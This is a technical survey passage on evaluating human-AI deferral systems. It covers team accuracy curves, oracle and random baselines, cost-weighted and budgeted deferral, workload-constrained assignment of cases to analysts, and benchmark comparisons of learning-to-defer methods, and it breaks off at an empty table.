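The area under a team curve is its average height over all coverages. Ponomarev and Agafonov, in *Learning to Defer with Better Features*, calculate it by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. If the $N$ points have coverages $c_i$ and team accuracies $t_i$, in order of increasing coverage, the area is

$$\text{AC-AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(c_{i+1}-c_i)(t_{i+1}+t_i)$$

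The score for each image comes from a network with one output for each class and one for deferring. The score is the probability of the most likely class minus the probability of deferring, and the images with the lowest scores go to the human first.

The area can also be written in terms of where the decisive items come in the order of deferral. Let a position of 0 mean deferred first and 1 mean deferred last. An item that only the human gets right counts as correct from the moment the human takes it over, so an early position is better. An item that only the AI gets right counts until the AI loses it, so a late position is better. If $q_H$ and $q_A$ are the average positions of these two groups and $s_{\text{both}}$ is the share of items both parties get right, then

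$$\text{area} = s_{\text{both}} + s_H(1-q_H) + s_A\,q_A$$

Random ordering puts both averages at one half, for an area of $(A+H)/2$, which is 0.725 in the running example. The oracle defers all the items that only the human gets right first and all those that only the AI gets right last, so $q_H = s_H/2$ and $q_A = 1 - s_A/2$. Its area is

$$O - \frac{s_A^2+s_H^2}{2} = 0.90 - \frac{0.0625+0.01}{2} \approx 0.864$$

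An unadjusted area is hard to interpret because the useful part of the scale is so short. Here it runs from 0.725 to 0.864, and in another dataset it might run from 0.93 to 0.97. Subtracting the random area and dividing by the distance between the two gives the area version of the share of the gap closed:

$$\frac{\text{area}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

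The best rule for clear and blurred images has an area of 0.774 and closes 35% of the gap, compared with 71% at its peak. The share is lower for the area because the area also includes coverages at which the rule must send clear images to the human, even though the AI reads them better.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) uses this ratio for the special case of a human who is always right, and calls it the prediction rejection ratio. A ratio of 1 is optimal and 0 is random. A negative ratio means the model is more uncertain about its right answers than its wrong ones.

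With an infallible human, the team's error rate is the number of errors the AI makes on the items it keeps, divided by the total number of items. This is the generalised risk of Traub and colleagues. Substituting their formula for the area under its curve reduces the prediction rejection ratio to $2\times\text{AUROC}-1$. In the ten-item example, 15 of 21 right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the ratio is 43%. With the human in the table above, who gets only six of the ten items right, the same ordering by confidence closes 3% of the gap, while ordering by estimated advantage closes 62%. An ordering can therefore have a fairly good prediction rejection ratio and still be almost useless for dividing work with a human who makes mistakes.

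*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the same name and formula for a ratio based on the average quality of the answers the model doesn't reject. That version doesn't include any human answers, so it belongs with the risk-coverage measures.

*Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (Ponomarev, 2026) also ranks items by the expected benefit of delegating them, which lets a user set the coverage without retraining the deferral rule. The paper proposes an integral metric, a single number for how well an algorithm uses information about the strengths and weaknesses of both the model and the expert. It examines the metric's best theoretical value and proposes an optimal deferral algorithm. A trained scorer outperformed earlier methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each judged by about 51 people.

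### Curves that cross

If one method's curve is above another's at every coverage, the area under it is larger, and that method is better for any purpose that depends on accuracy alone. When the curves cross, each method is more accurate at some coverages, and the area averages over these differences.

Suppose a second chooser in the running example can't detect blur but can pick out 60 images on which the human gets 2 more right than the AI. On the other 40, the AI gets 17 more right. The chooser's best rule defers the 60 to the human first.

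| | Rule based on blur | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 40% coverage | 76% | 82% |
| Accuracy at 75% coverage | 86% | 81% |
| Highest accuracy | 86% | 82% |
| Area over all coverages | 0.774 | 0.780 |
| Average accuracy from 50% to 100% coverage | 83% | 81% |

The curves cross at about 59% coverage. The second rule has the larger area under its curve, but an organisation free to choose its coverage would get 4 more points of accuracy from the first. The second is better only if the human has to handle more than 41% of the items, perhaps because a regulation limits what the AI may do.

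Soen and colleagues found a crossing of this kind on PathMNIST, a collection of pathology images. A two-stage baseline performed well at deferral rates below about 30%, but above that it was significantly worse than a version of their own method. In Ponomarev and Agafonov's tests on photographs and galaxy images, Mozannar and Sontag's method had the best area under the curve, while a later method by Verma and Nalisnick often had the highest peak. Ponomarev and Agafonov therefore report the area, the peak accuracy and the coverage at which the peak occurs.

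Mozannar and Sontag compared their method with a confidence-based one on five chest X-ray findings, using a simulated expert. They reported the average difference between the curves across all coverages and the difference between their maxima. A large average difference with a near-zero difference in maxima would mean that the method helps mainly at coverages nobody would choose if accuracy were the only concern.

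The vertical axis in those tests was the AUROC of the combined system. Unlike accuracy, AUROC can't be calculated one item at a time and averaged, because it is based on comparing each positive case with every negative one. The straight random-allocation line and the oracle formula for accuracy therefore don't apply to AUROC.

### Joint risk in a study of ovarian ultrasound

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) drew team curves using real doctors' readings. Their dataset has 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, collected at 20 centres in eight countries on 21 different ultrasound systems. The correct labels came from histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, rather than from anyone's reading of the images. Sixty-six doctors assessed the examinations, 33 of them experts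 with more than five years' experience. About 14 doctors assessed each examination, so the human column depends much less on which doctors took part than in datasets with a single answer per item.

The AI reads first. If its certainty is above a threshold it gives the diagnosis, and otherwise a doctor does. Konuk and colleagues define the joint risk at coverage $\tau$ as

$$\text{JRC}(\tau) = R_m(\tau) + R_h(\tau)$$

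where $R_m$ is the model's risk and $R_h$ the humans'. The sum is the team's error rate only if each term is a number of errors divided by all the items. Suppose that under the running policy, the human is wrong on 7 of 20 items and the AI on 9 of 80. Counted over all 100 items, the terms are 7% and 9%, and their sum is the team's true error rate of 16%. If each term were an error rate on that party's own items, they would be 35% and 11%, and the sum of 46% would describe nothing.

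Konuk and colleagues' description of the curve fits only the first reading. They state that an uninformative certainty score yields a straight line between the human's risk and the AI's. If each party's errors were divided by its own number of items, random allocation in the running example would instead give 35% + 20% = 55% at every coverage between 0% and 100%.

Papers on learning to defer use the same count in their training objectives. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, count one error whenever the classifier answers wrongly or the system defers to an expert who is wrong, and average over all items. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, define the loss in the same way, but one of their plots, labelled as accuracy against coverage, shows the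 classifier's accuracy on only the items it kept. That plot is a risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of error. The two kinds of curve differ at low coverage, where a team curve must approach the human's accuracy.

Verma and Nalisnick plot the team's results separately against a budget that caps the share of items the system may defer. A budget curve can stay level where a coverage curve falls, because the system doesn't have to use the whole budget. With a budget of 50%, the rule for clear and blurred images would still defer only the 25 blurred ones and score 86%. If it had to defer exactly half the images, it would score 79%.

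Konuk and colleagues object to AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, mainly because it ignores the patients the model passes on to doctors. In their illustration, the model's risk on the patients it diagnoses rises steadily with coverage. Someone using that curve to set the AI's share of the work would give it none, since a model that always abstains never makes an error. The joint curve for the same system also counts the doctors' errors on the remaining patients, and it is lowest at intermediate coverage.

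That low point exists because the doctors' error rate rose less steeply than the AI's as the AI became less certain, so below a certain level of certainty the doctors were better. Ranking patients by the AI's certainty worked here without any estimate of the doctors' accuracy on each patient.

### Where the ultrasound curves peaked

The researchers tested seven ways of building or adjusting the same kind of image classifier, including a standard network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble. For each, they measured joint risk and a joint F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall computed from both parties' diagnoses together. The in-domain test used 278 patients from the same centres as the training data. Two harder tests used data from two hospitals and 15 ultrasound devices held out of training.

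At the best coverage, every joint system beat both the doctors alone and its own AI alone. This is partly automatic, because the ends of each curve are the doctors alone and the AI alone, so its highest point can't be below either. The size of the improvement is more informative. On images from unseen devices, the joint F1 was about 4% higher than for either the AI or the doctors, and doctors had to read only a quarter of the cases. That figure is still somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best coverage in hindsight and, for each type of model, reported whichever measure of certainty gave the lowest joint risk at any threshold.

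In the in-domain test, the network with temperature scaling did best at 95% coverage, while Stein variational gradient descent did best at 60% and so needed eight times as much of the doctors' time. In the two harder tests, the AI alone lost its advantage over the doctors, and the joint systems needed more readings by doctors to perform well.

Konuk and colleagues point out that temperature scaling looked unremarkable on the usual measures, including AURC, yet had the best peak result in-domain. This is weak evidence that the usual measures mislead. Temperature scaling seldom changes the order of a model's confidence scores, and the scaled and unscaled networks had the same in-domain area summaries to three decimal places. With 278 patients, small differences between peaks may well be due to chance.

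Those summaries are partial areas under the joint F1 curve, from a minimum coverage $\gamma$ up to 1, with $\gamma$ set to 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Restricting the range leaves out coverages at which doctors would read most of the scans, and so avoids some of the problems caused by crossing curves. Dividing an area by the width of its range gives the average F1. Without that step, even a perfect system would score only 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. The standard network's area of 0.394 at $\gamma = 0.5$ is an average F1 of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.793 it achieved with no doctors, so the average does not show its gain at the peak.

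The values for $\gamma = 0.9$ are harder to explain. After the same conversion, the averages for all seven models are 3 to 6 points below the AI's F1 alone, both in-domain and at the unseen hospitals. Since the curve for temperature scaling peaked inside that range, the calculation probably leaves out a small part of it. Comparisons between models should still hold, because the same part would be missing for each.

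In-domain, the areas from 0.5 upwards ranged only from 0.388 to 0.394. At the unseen hospitals the ensemble scored 0.380, against 0.364 to 0.374 for the others, which Konuk and colleagues read as a slight advantage for ensembles. But the ensemble was also the most accurate there without doctors, with an F1 of 0.760 against 0.717 to 0.732. Its average F1 over the range was also 0.76, while the standard network averaged 0.74, compared with 0.723 alone. The ensemble's lead therefore seems to come from better diagnoses by the AI rather than better choices about which patients to refer.

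The researchers also tried an arrangement in which the AI and a non-expert doctor both assess every patient, and an expert makes the decision when the two disagree or the AI abstains. The results followed the same general pattern and varied less with the choice of model and coverage. Because at least one doctor assesses every patient, coverage no longer measures how much work the AI saves.

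## Choosing a point on the curve when errors and human time have costs

With the rule for clear and blurred images, team accuracy peaks at 75% coverage, where the team gets 86 of the 100 images right. This is the best coverage if the human's time is free, but if each human answer costs money, deferring the last few images may not gain enough accuracy to justify the expense.

### The cost of a human answer

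Let $c$ be the extra cost of a human answer over an AI answer, measured in errors. If an error costs €50 and a human answer costs €10 more than an AI answer, $c$ is 0.2. The total cost per item is then

$$\text{error rate} + c \times \text{deferral rate}$$

Deferring item $x$ lowers the expected number of errors by $p_H(x) - p_A(x)$ and adds $c$ to the cost. The best rule therefore defers when

$$p_H(x) - p_A(x) > c$$

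Soen and colleagues give a version of this rule for any measure of loss and credit it to Chow. When $c$ is zero, the rule is the best attainable rule from earlier. When the human is always right, it becomes a reject option, in which the AI declines whenever its chance of error exceeds $c$.

Suppose the chooser in the running example can also tell badly blurred images from slightly blurred ones:

| Images | Number | AI right | Human right | Gain per image deferred |
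|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Badly blurred** | 10 | 3 | 7 | +0.40 |
| **Slightly blurred** | 15 | 8 | 10 | +0.13 |
| **Clear** | 75 | 69 | 48 | −0.28 |

The total cost for all 100 images depends on $c$ as follows:

| Images deferred | Errors | Total cost if $c$ = 0.05 | Total cost if $c$ = 0.2 | Total cost if $c$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| Badly blurred | 16 | 16.5 | **18** | 21 |
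| All blurred | 14 | **15.25** | 19 | 26.5 |
| All | 35 | 40 | 55 | 85 |

The gain per image deferred is the slope of the team curve when the horizontal axis is the deferral rate. Points with equal total cost lie on a straight line of slope $c$, and the best point is where the highest such line touches the curve. On a smooth curve, the slope at that point equals $c$. This curve has corners, so the best point is the corner where the slope falls from above $c$ to below it. When $c$ is 0.2, that corner is at 10 deferred images, where the slope falls from 0.40 to 0.13. (If the horizontal axis is coverage, the slopes change sign.)

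A rough value of $c$ is often enough. Here, any value between 0.13 and 0.40 leads to the same choice. A curve measured on real data may be bumpy and have a slope of $c$ in several places, so it is safer to calculate the total cost at every point on validation data and choose the point where it is lowest.

A developer can add the cost $c$ to the decision rule after training or build it into the training objective. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that building it in can damage the classifier. In the version of Mozannar and Sontag's training loss that they analyse, a positive $c$ shifts some probability onto every wrong label. For example, with 100 classes, a $c$ of 0.1 and an item the expert gets wrong, the ideal output under this loss gives the true label a probability of 10% and each wrong label 0.9%, even if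 the true label is certain. With limited training data, a classifier can easily confuse labels separated by such a small margin. In tests on photographs, systems trained with a high $c$ did significantly worse than an ordinary classifier that deferred nothing.

Narasimhan and colleagues instead train with the cost $c$ set to zero, estimate the human's and the model's chances of being right, and add $c$ to the threshold afterwards.

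### A fixed limit on human time

Sometimes the amount of human time is fixed. If the human can read at most 10 images, the best rule defers the 10 badly blurred ones and the team scores 84%.

A limit of this kind works like a cost. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when each party must handle a fixed share of the items, the best policy gives each item to the party with the highest value of

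$$\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a$$

where $\mu_a(x)$ is party $a$'s chance of being right and $\lambda_a$ is a constant called a shadow price, which reflects how scarce that party's time is. In the example, an eleventh reading would go to a slightly blurred image and gain 0.13 correct answers on average. Buying it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.13 errors.

Wu and colleagues fix each party's share exactly, whereas a cap lets some of the human's time go unused.

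The oracle should have the same limit on human time as the policy. If the human has time for five images, the oracle can send them only five of the 10 that the human alone gets right, so it scores 85% instead of 90%. This is the oracle curve's value at 95% coverage.

A policy that defers five badly blurred images has an expected accuracy of 82%, so its regret is 8 points against the unlimited oracle and 3 points against the limited oracle. The 5-point difference comes from the shortage of human time. The remaining 3 points are unavoidable, because no rule with the same information and the same limit can have a higher expected accuracy. Measuring regret against the unlimited oracle would make the best possible policy look poor.

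### Budgeted error

Some learning-to-defer papers limit deferral after training and report the resulting error rate. Cao and colleagues adopt the deferral budget of Verma and Nalisnick and report a "budgeted error" for budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. If a system defers more than its budget allows, the deferred items with the lowest estimated expert accuracy go back to the classifier; otherwise, its error rate is unchanged.

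This procedure can take back the wrong items because it ignores the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a system defers two items but has budget to defer only one. On the first item, the expert has a 90% chance of being right and the classifier 85%. On the second, the expert has a 70% chance and the classifier 20%. The procedure takes back the second item, for an expected 1.1 correct answers, while taking back the first would give 1.55.

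The published figures also look wrong. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, Mozannar and Sontag's method had an error rate of 3.8% while deferring 59% of the images. When it could defer at most 10%, its error rate was 50.3%. Cao and colleagues' own method deferred only 6% of the images, which is within that limit, so its error rate stayed at 3.65%.

On chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag's method had an error rate of 10.3% while deferring 84.5% of the images. Meeting a 10% deferral budget meant returning 74.5% of all the X-rays to the classifier, and the error rate rose to 77.5%. The classifier would have to be wrong on at least 90% of the returned X-rays, while random guessing on this yes-or-no question would be wrong on about half. A classifier trained alongside a deferral rule may well do badly on items it normally defers, but the calculation probably counted nearly every returned item as an error.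 If so, these figures mostly measure how far each method exceeded its budget.

In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), "budget" has a different meaning, the cost of asking experts for answers during training.

### Missed cases and false alarms

So far every error has counted equally. Suppose instead that the running example is a test for a disease, and a missed case counts 10 times as much as a false alarm. Of the 10 images that only the human gets right, the AI misses the disease on four and raises a false alarm on six.

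If human time is free and unlimited, the hindsight oracle's choices stay the same. It still gives each decisive item to the party that gets it right, and if both parties are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they make the same mistake. (With three or more possible answers, one wrong answer may cost more than another, so the allocation can matter even when both are wrong.)

The oracle's choices change when human time is limited or has a cost. If the human has time for only five images, an oracle that minimizes errors can defer any five of the 10 that the AI gets wrong, but one that minimizes cost must include all four missed cases. If human time is unlimited but each human answer costs as much as two false alarms, the oracle defers only the four missed cases and leaves the six false alarms with the AI.

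Leaving aside the cost of human time, cost-weighted regret adds up the costs of the errors on misallocated items:

$$\text{cost-weighted regret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{misallocated}} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the cost of the error on item $i$. This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Earlier, the policy that deferred 20 images scored 84%, and the one that deferred 30 well-chosen images scored 85%. Suppose their misallocations led to these errors:

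| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Regret per 100 images, counting errors | Regret per 100 images, weighted by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 images deferred** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **30 images deferred** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 23 |

The less accurate policy is better whenever a missed case costs more than 1.5 false alarms.

The best attainable rule must now compare expected costs instead of chances of being right. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of some kind of image, but all its errors are missed cases. Its expected cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the human is right on 80% of the same images, but all the errors are false alarms, the expected cost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These images should go to the human, even though the human is less accurate.

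At these costs, the AI should also change its own answers, reporting the disease whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A researcher therefore has to update these answers before calculating the oracle or the regret.

### Several people with separate workloads

In fraud review, some errors cost more than others, human time is limited, and many people share the work. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe online shops where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps 5% of them. If one analyst is better than the others on every case, sending each case to the most accurate person would give that analyst all the cases. Leitão and colleagues suggest reserving this analyst for the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to err.

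More precisely, the best analyst should get the cases where their advantage over the others is greatest. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one of two cases:

| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | 95% | 90% |
| **Case 2** | 90% | 50% |

If each case in order goes to the best available person, Ana gets case 1 and Ben gets case 2, for an expected 1.45 correct decisions. Swapping them raises this to 1.80, so finding the best allocation requires looking at all the cases together.

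Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, treat this as an assignment problem. Let $P_{ij}$ be the estimated chance that option $j$ gives the right decision on case $i$. The options are each analyst, automatic acceptance and automatic rejection. With $A_{ij}$ equal to 1 if case $i$ goes to option $j$ and 0 otherwise, the system solves

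$$\max_A \sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}A_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j A_{ij}=1 \ \text{ for every case},\qquad \sum_i A_{ij}=H_{bj}\ \text{ for every analyst}$$

$H_{bj}$ is the number of cases analyst $j$ handles in batch $b$, such as one day's work. (The published formula has "arg min", but the text makes clear that the aim is to maximise.) Replacing the last equals sign with "at most" turns the workloads into upper limits. Separate batches matter because an analyst can't use Tuesday's free time to clear Monday's cases. The system uses the workloads only when it assigns cases, so it doesn't need retraining when someone takes a day off.

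Alves and colleagues train one model for the whole team to estimate the chance that a given analyst will be right on a given case. The model needs only one analyst's decision per training case. They give more expensive errors more weight in training.

The system was tested on synthetic bank account applications based on real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier each decided roughly a tenth of the flagged cases. The six scenarios combined two alert thresholds with three costs for a false alarm. The main comparison was with an existing learning-to-defer method that sends each case to the analyst with the highest estimated accuracy, or to the next best if that analyst is at capacity. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, in units where a missed fraud costs 1.

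| Alert model's false-positive rate | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random allocation | Case-by-case method | Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

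Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. Their system was significantly better than the baselines in five scenarios, but in the first it performed about as well as random allocation. At the lowest false-alarm cost, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right. The case-by-case method did no better than random allocation in three scenarios, so estimating each analyst's accuracy can fail to improve on random allocation when workloads are fixed.

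The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because all 25 runs of each scenario used the same simulated team. The runs combined five training samples with five sets of workloads. The costs also leave out the analysts' pay, and a real classifier could handle far more than a tenth of the alerts. The experiment therefore tests how well the system assigns cases at fixed workloads, not how much work people should do. Because the main results include no oracle with the same workloads, they don't show how much further the costs could fall.

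Selective assignment also makes it harder to judge the analysts. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their measured accuracy may fall below that of less skilled colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide data for retraining. *FiFAR* (2023) provides a public dataset for further tests, with decisions from 50 simulated fraud analysts and realistic workload limits.

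Wu and colleagues extend the problem to systems that learn each party's strengths while assigning work. For each new item, their system subtracts a penalty from each party's estimated chance of being right and assigns the item to the party with the highest result. The penalty grows when a party has received more than its share. They measure regret against the best policy that has the same workload shares and already knows everyone's accuracy on each kind of item. Over $T$ items, total regret is at most $\eta T$ plus the regret of the underlying learning method, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\eta$ tightens this bound but lets workloads drift further from their targets. In tests with people, classifiers and language models, the system beat random allocation, which is a weak baseline because it ignores everything known about the items.

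## How close trained deferral systems come on benchmark data

Researchers have developed three main ways for a system to choose between the AI and the human. They compare these methods on benchmark datasets, but in most of the datasets a simulation or a second neural network stands in for the human.

### Three ways to make the choice

The oldest method, selective prediction, uses only the model's confidence and requires no data about the human. It puts items in the best order if the human is equally accurate on all of them, because the human's advantage is then largest where the AI is least confident.

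A second method, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates how likely the classifier and the human each are to be right. The classifier learns the task, a second model learns from past answers when the human tends to be right, and each item goes to the classifier or the human, whichever has the higher estimate. If the estimates are accurate, this is the best attainable rule for assigning items with that classifier.

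The third method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so training can focus on items the human gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the benefit with two groups of items and a human who is perfect on the larger group. A simple classifier trained on both groups may fit neither. If the human takes the larger group, the same kind of classifier can fit the smaller one. In 200 simulated versions of this problem, joint training beat separate estimates by an average of 6.4 points.

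Their network has one output for each label and an extra one for deferring. Let $p_y$ be the probability it gives to the correct label, $p_\perp$ the probability it gives to deferring, and $h$ equal 1 if the human is right and 0 otherwise. The training loss on one item is

$$-\log p_y - h\log p_\perp$$

When the human is wrong, only the first term remains, and the network learns to answer. When the human is right, the loss rewards both answering correctly and deferring, although the system needs only one of them. Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that accepts either:

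$$-2\log\,(p_y + h\,p_\perp)$$

Suppose the human is right and the network assigns 90% probability to deferring and 10% to the correct label. The new loss is zero, but the older one is 2.4, so training with the older loss continues to push the classifier to fit an item the human will handle anyway, which uses capacity a small model doesn't have to spare.

A drawback of joint training is that the whole system may need retraining when a different person takes over.

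### Two points that do not rank the methods

Mozannar and Sontag's main test with real human answers used the CIFAR-10H photographs. For each photograph, they drew one answer at random from those of about 50 annotators, creating a simulated human with 95.22% accuracy. They used half of the 10,000 photographs to help train the system and the other half to test it. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

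| Method | Team accuracy | Coverage | AI's accuracy on the images it kept | Human's accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Joint training, deferral learned in a second step | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.1% | 92.8% |
| Separate estimates | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.1% | 91.2% |

Joint training had the highest accuracy but used much more human time. Per 10,000 photographs, it made 371 errors and needed 4,833 human answers, while separate estimates made 491 errors and needed 2,052. Each error avoided took about 23 extra human answers. If a human answer costs more than about 4% of the cost of an error, separate estimates cost less overall.

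This comparison doesn't show which method chooses better. Raising the threshold for the AI to answer would have lowered the separate-estimates system's coverage, and its accuracy at that coverage might have been above or below 96.29%. Ranking the methods would require both curves, or at least both accuracies at the same coverage.

Comparing each system with the human alone is more informative. The system that used separate estimates scored slightly below the human's 95.22%, so its only benefit was saving four-fifths of the human's time. The jointly trained system scored 1.07 points above the human and saved about half of the human's time.

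The distance to the hindsight oracle is unknown because the results don't include the share of photographs that both parties get wrong. The oracle's accuracy must be between the team's and 100%, so the regret of joint training is between 0 and 3.71 points. The random-allocation line can't be drawn either, because the results don't include the classifier's accuracy on all the photographs.

Mozannar and Sontag published full curves for chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist. In the version they plotted, the radiologist was always right on X-rays that showed support devices, such as tubes, and right 70% of the time on the others. Joint training was best at every coverage, followed by separate estimates and then model confidence alone. Joint training's highest AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 above that of separate estimates, depending on the finding. When the simulated radiologist was equally accurate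 on every X-ray, separate estimates did no better than model confidence alone, as expected.

### A wider benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues compared their new loss with six earlier methods on synthetic data and on five datasets with human answers. They set the error probabilities in the synthetic data themselves, so one can calculate both the best attainable accuracy and the oracle's accuracy on that data.

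In one version, a straight boundary divides the items into two regions. In the first region, the best classifier is right 95% of the time and the human 60%. In the second, the labels are random given the classifier's inputs, so it is right half the time, while the human is right 90% of the time. The best reported error rate, 7.5%, implies that the regions are equally large. The human alone then scores 75%, and the best rule scores 92.5%. If their errors are independent, the classifier and the human are both wrong on 2% of the items in the first region and 5% in the second, so the oracle scores 96.5%.

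| Allocation | Accuracy | Share of the oracle's gain over the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.0% | 0% |
| Best earlier method | 78.6% | 17% |
| New loss | 82.2% | 33% |
| Exact search for the best linear pair | 88.8% | 64% |
| Best attainable rule | 92.5% | 81% |
| Hindsight oracle | 96.5% | 100% |

Most of the earlier methods' regret was therefore avoidable. The best of them was 17.9 points below the oracle, and only 4 of those points were due to luck. The exact search directly minimises the number of training errors instead of a smoother loss, but it is practical only for linear models and moderately sized datasets. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the problem is computationally hard even when some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no errors.

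These results come from small linear models trained on 1,000 items, and a classifier has much to gain from specialising under those conditions. On the real datasets, where most of the models were neural networks, the new loss was competitive with the best earlier method on each task but did not consistently beat it. The human and classifier together were often more accurate than either alone.

The benchmark shows each method's chosen operating point and a curve for other thresholds, which avoids the problem with the CIFAR-10H comparison. But some of the test sets are very small. One dataset has 240 test images, a fifth of its 1,200 total, so a single image changes the accuracy by 0.4 points.

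### Deferral with fixed models in 2026

Retraining a large classifier for each new expert takes a lot of compute, so Soen and colleagues keep the base model and the expert fixed and train only a small network that determines when to defer. Its inputs are the base model's ten highest probabilities, how spread out the model's probabilities are, and its predicted class, but not the image.

The method, called density-ratio estimation, uses two hypothetical reweighted versions of the training data. One gives more weight to images the base model handles well, and the other to images the expert handles well. The small network learns to tell the two versions apart, and the system defers images that look more typical of the expert's version.

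With right-or-wrong scoring, the density-ratio method ranks images by how large the expert's chance of being right is relative to the base model's, as well as by the expert's advantage in percentage points. Suppose the base model and the expert have a 90% and a 95% chance of being right on one image, and 20% and 25% on another. The advantage is 5 points in both cases, but the method defers the second image before the first. It therefore has no theoretical edge over an accurate estimate of the advantage, but it may be easier to learn from limited data.

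The tests used 100-class photographs (CIFAR-100), pathology images (PathMNIST), skin images (DermaMNIST) and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the three smaller datasets, Soen and colleagues also tested the methods after damaging the training data in three ways:

- They gave random labels to the images in some classes.
- They kept 500 training images for some classes and only 50 for the rest.
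- They made the expert a specialist by removing most of its training images outside a few chosen classes.

The first two affected both networks, and the third only the expert. The data for training the deferral rule and for testing stayed clean.

The comparison covered model confidence alone, an earlier two-stage loss, and rules based on the predicted expert confidence or the predicted difference between the two parties' results. With half of the clean CIFAR-100 images deferred, all the methods except the two-stage one scored between 67.9% and 68.2% for one pair of networks, against 64.3% for random allocation. On the damaged datasets, the density-ratio method was usually best or second best. With a specialist expert, predicting the difference beat it on the skin images but failed badly on the pathology images.

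The ImageNet results show most clearly when the choice of method matters. The base model alone scores 67.57% and the ordinary expert 70.79%. The dog specialist, trained on all the dog images but only 4% of the others, scores 43.07%.

| Method | Ordinary expert, 25% deferred | Ordinary expert, 50% deferred | Dog specialist, 25% deferred | Dog specialist, 50% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random allocation | 68.38% | 69.18% | 61.45% | 55.32% |
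| Model confidence alone | 70.01% | 70.92% | 63.69% | 56.87% |
| Two-stage loss | 69.37% | 70.33% | 62.08% | 54.44% |
| Predicted expert confidence | 70.36% | 71.01% | 65.25% | 59.49% |
| Predicted difference | 70.17% | 71.01% | 66.12% | 61.23% |
| Density ratio | 70.17% | 70.96% | 66.46% | 61.61% |

With the ordinary expert, deferring by model confidence alone is within 0.4 points of the best method at both deferral rates. With the dog specialist, it is nearly 5 points behind at 50% deferral, because the images the base model is least confident about are often outside the specialist's expertise.

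The share of the gap to the oracle is again missing. Calculating it would take one more number for each pair of networks, the share of images that both get wrong.

The methods can still be compared, because the gap between random allocation and the oracle is the same for all of them when the networks and the deferral rate are the same. With the specialist and 50% deferral, the density-ratio method beats random allocation by 6.29 points and model confidence alone beats it by 1.55. Model confidence therefore closes about a quarter as much of the gap as the density-ratio method, whatever the oracle's score.

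But every figure in the table's specialist columns is below the 67.57% that the base model scores without help. ImageNet has about 120 dog classes. Soen and colleagues report accuracies on the non-dog images, which imply that the specialist is right on about 78% of dog images and the base model on about 71%. Deferring only the dog images, about 12% of the total, would raise accuracy by roughly 1 point. The lowest deferral rate in the table is twice that 12%, so the specialist columns show which method loses the least accuracy when the system has to defer too many images.

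Soen and colleagues trained each deferral rule 11 times with the same base model and expert, so the published margins of error don't measure how much the results would change with other networks.

### Deferral without training a deferral rule

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) choose among several experts without training a deferral rule. They use conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible labels. A researcher picks an error rate $\alpha$ and uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that the set contains the correct label at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the time.

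If the set contains one label, the AI answers. If it contains several, the item goes to the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart. Suppose the set for a skin image contains melanoma and ordinary mole. The image would go to a doctor who is 85% accurate on cases involving those two labels but 70% accurate overall, ahead of one who is 60% accurate on those cases but 80% accurate overall. Lowering $\alpha$ usually makes the sets larger and sends more work to people.

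The table shows the results for one of three classifiers, along with those of the strongest trained method in the comparison.

| | CIFAR-10H accuracy | CIFAR-10H images deferred | Skin-image accuracy | Skin images deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
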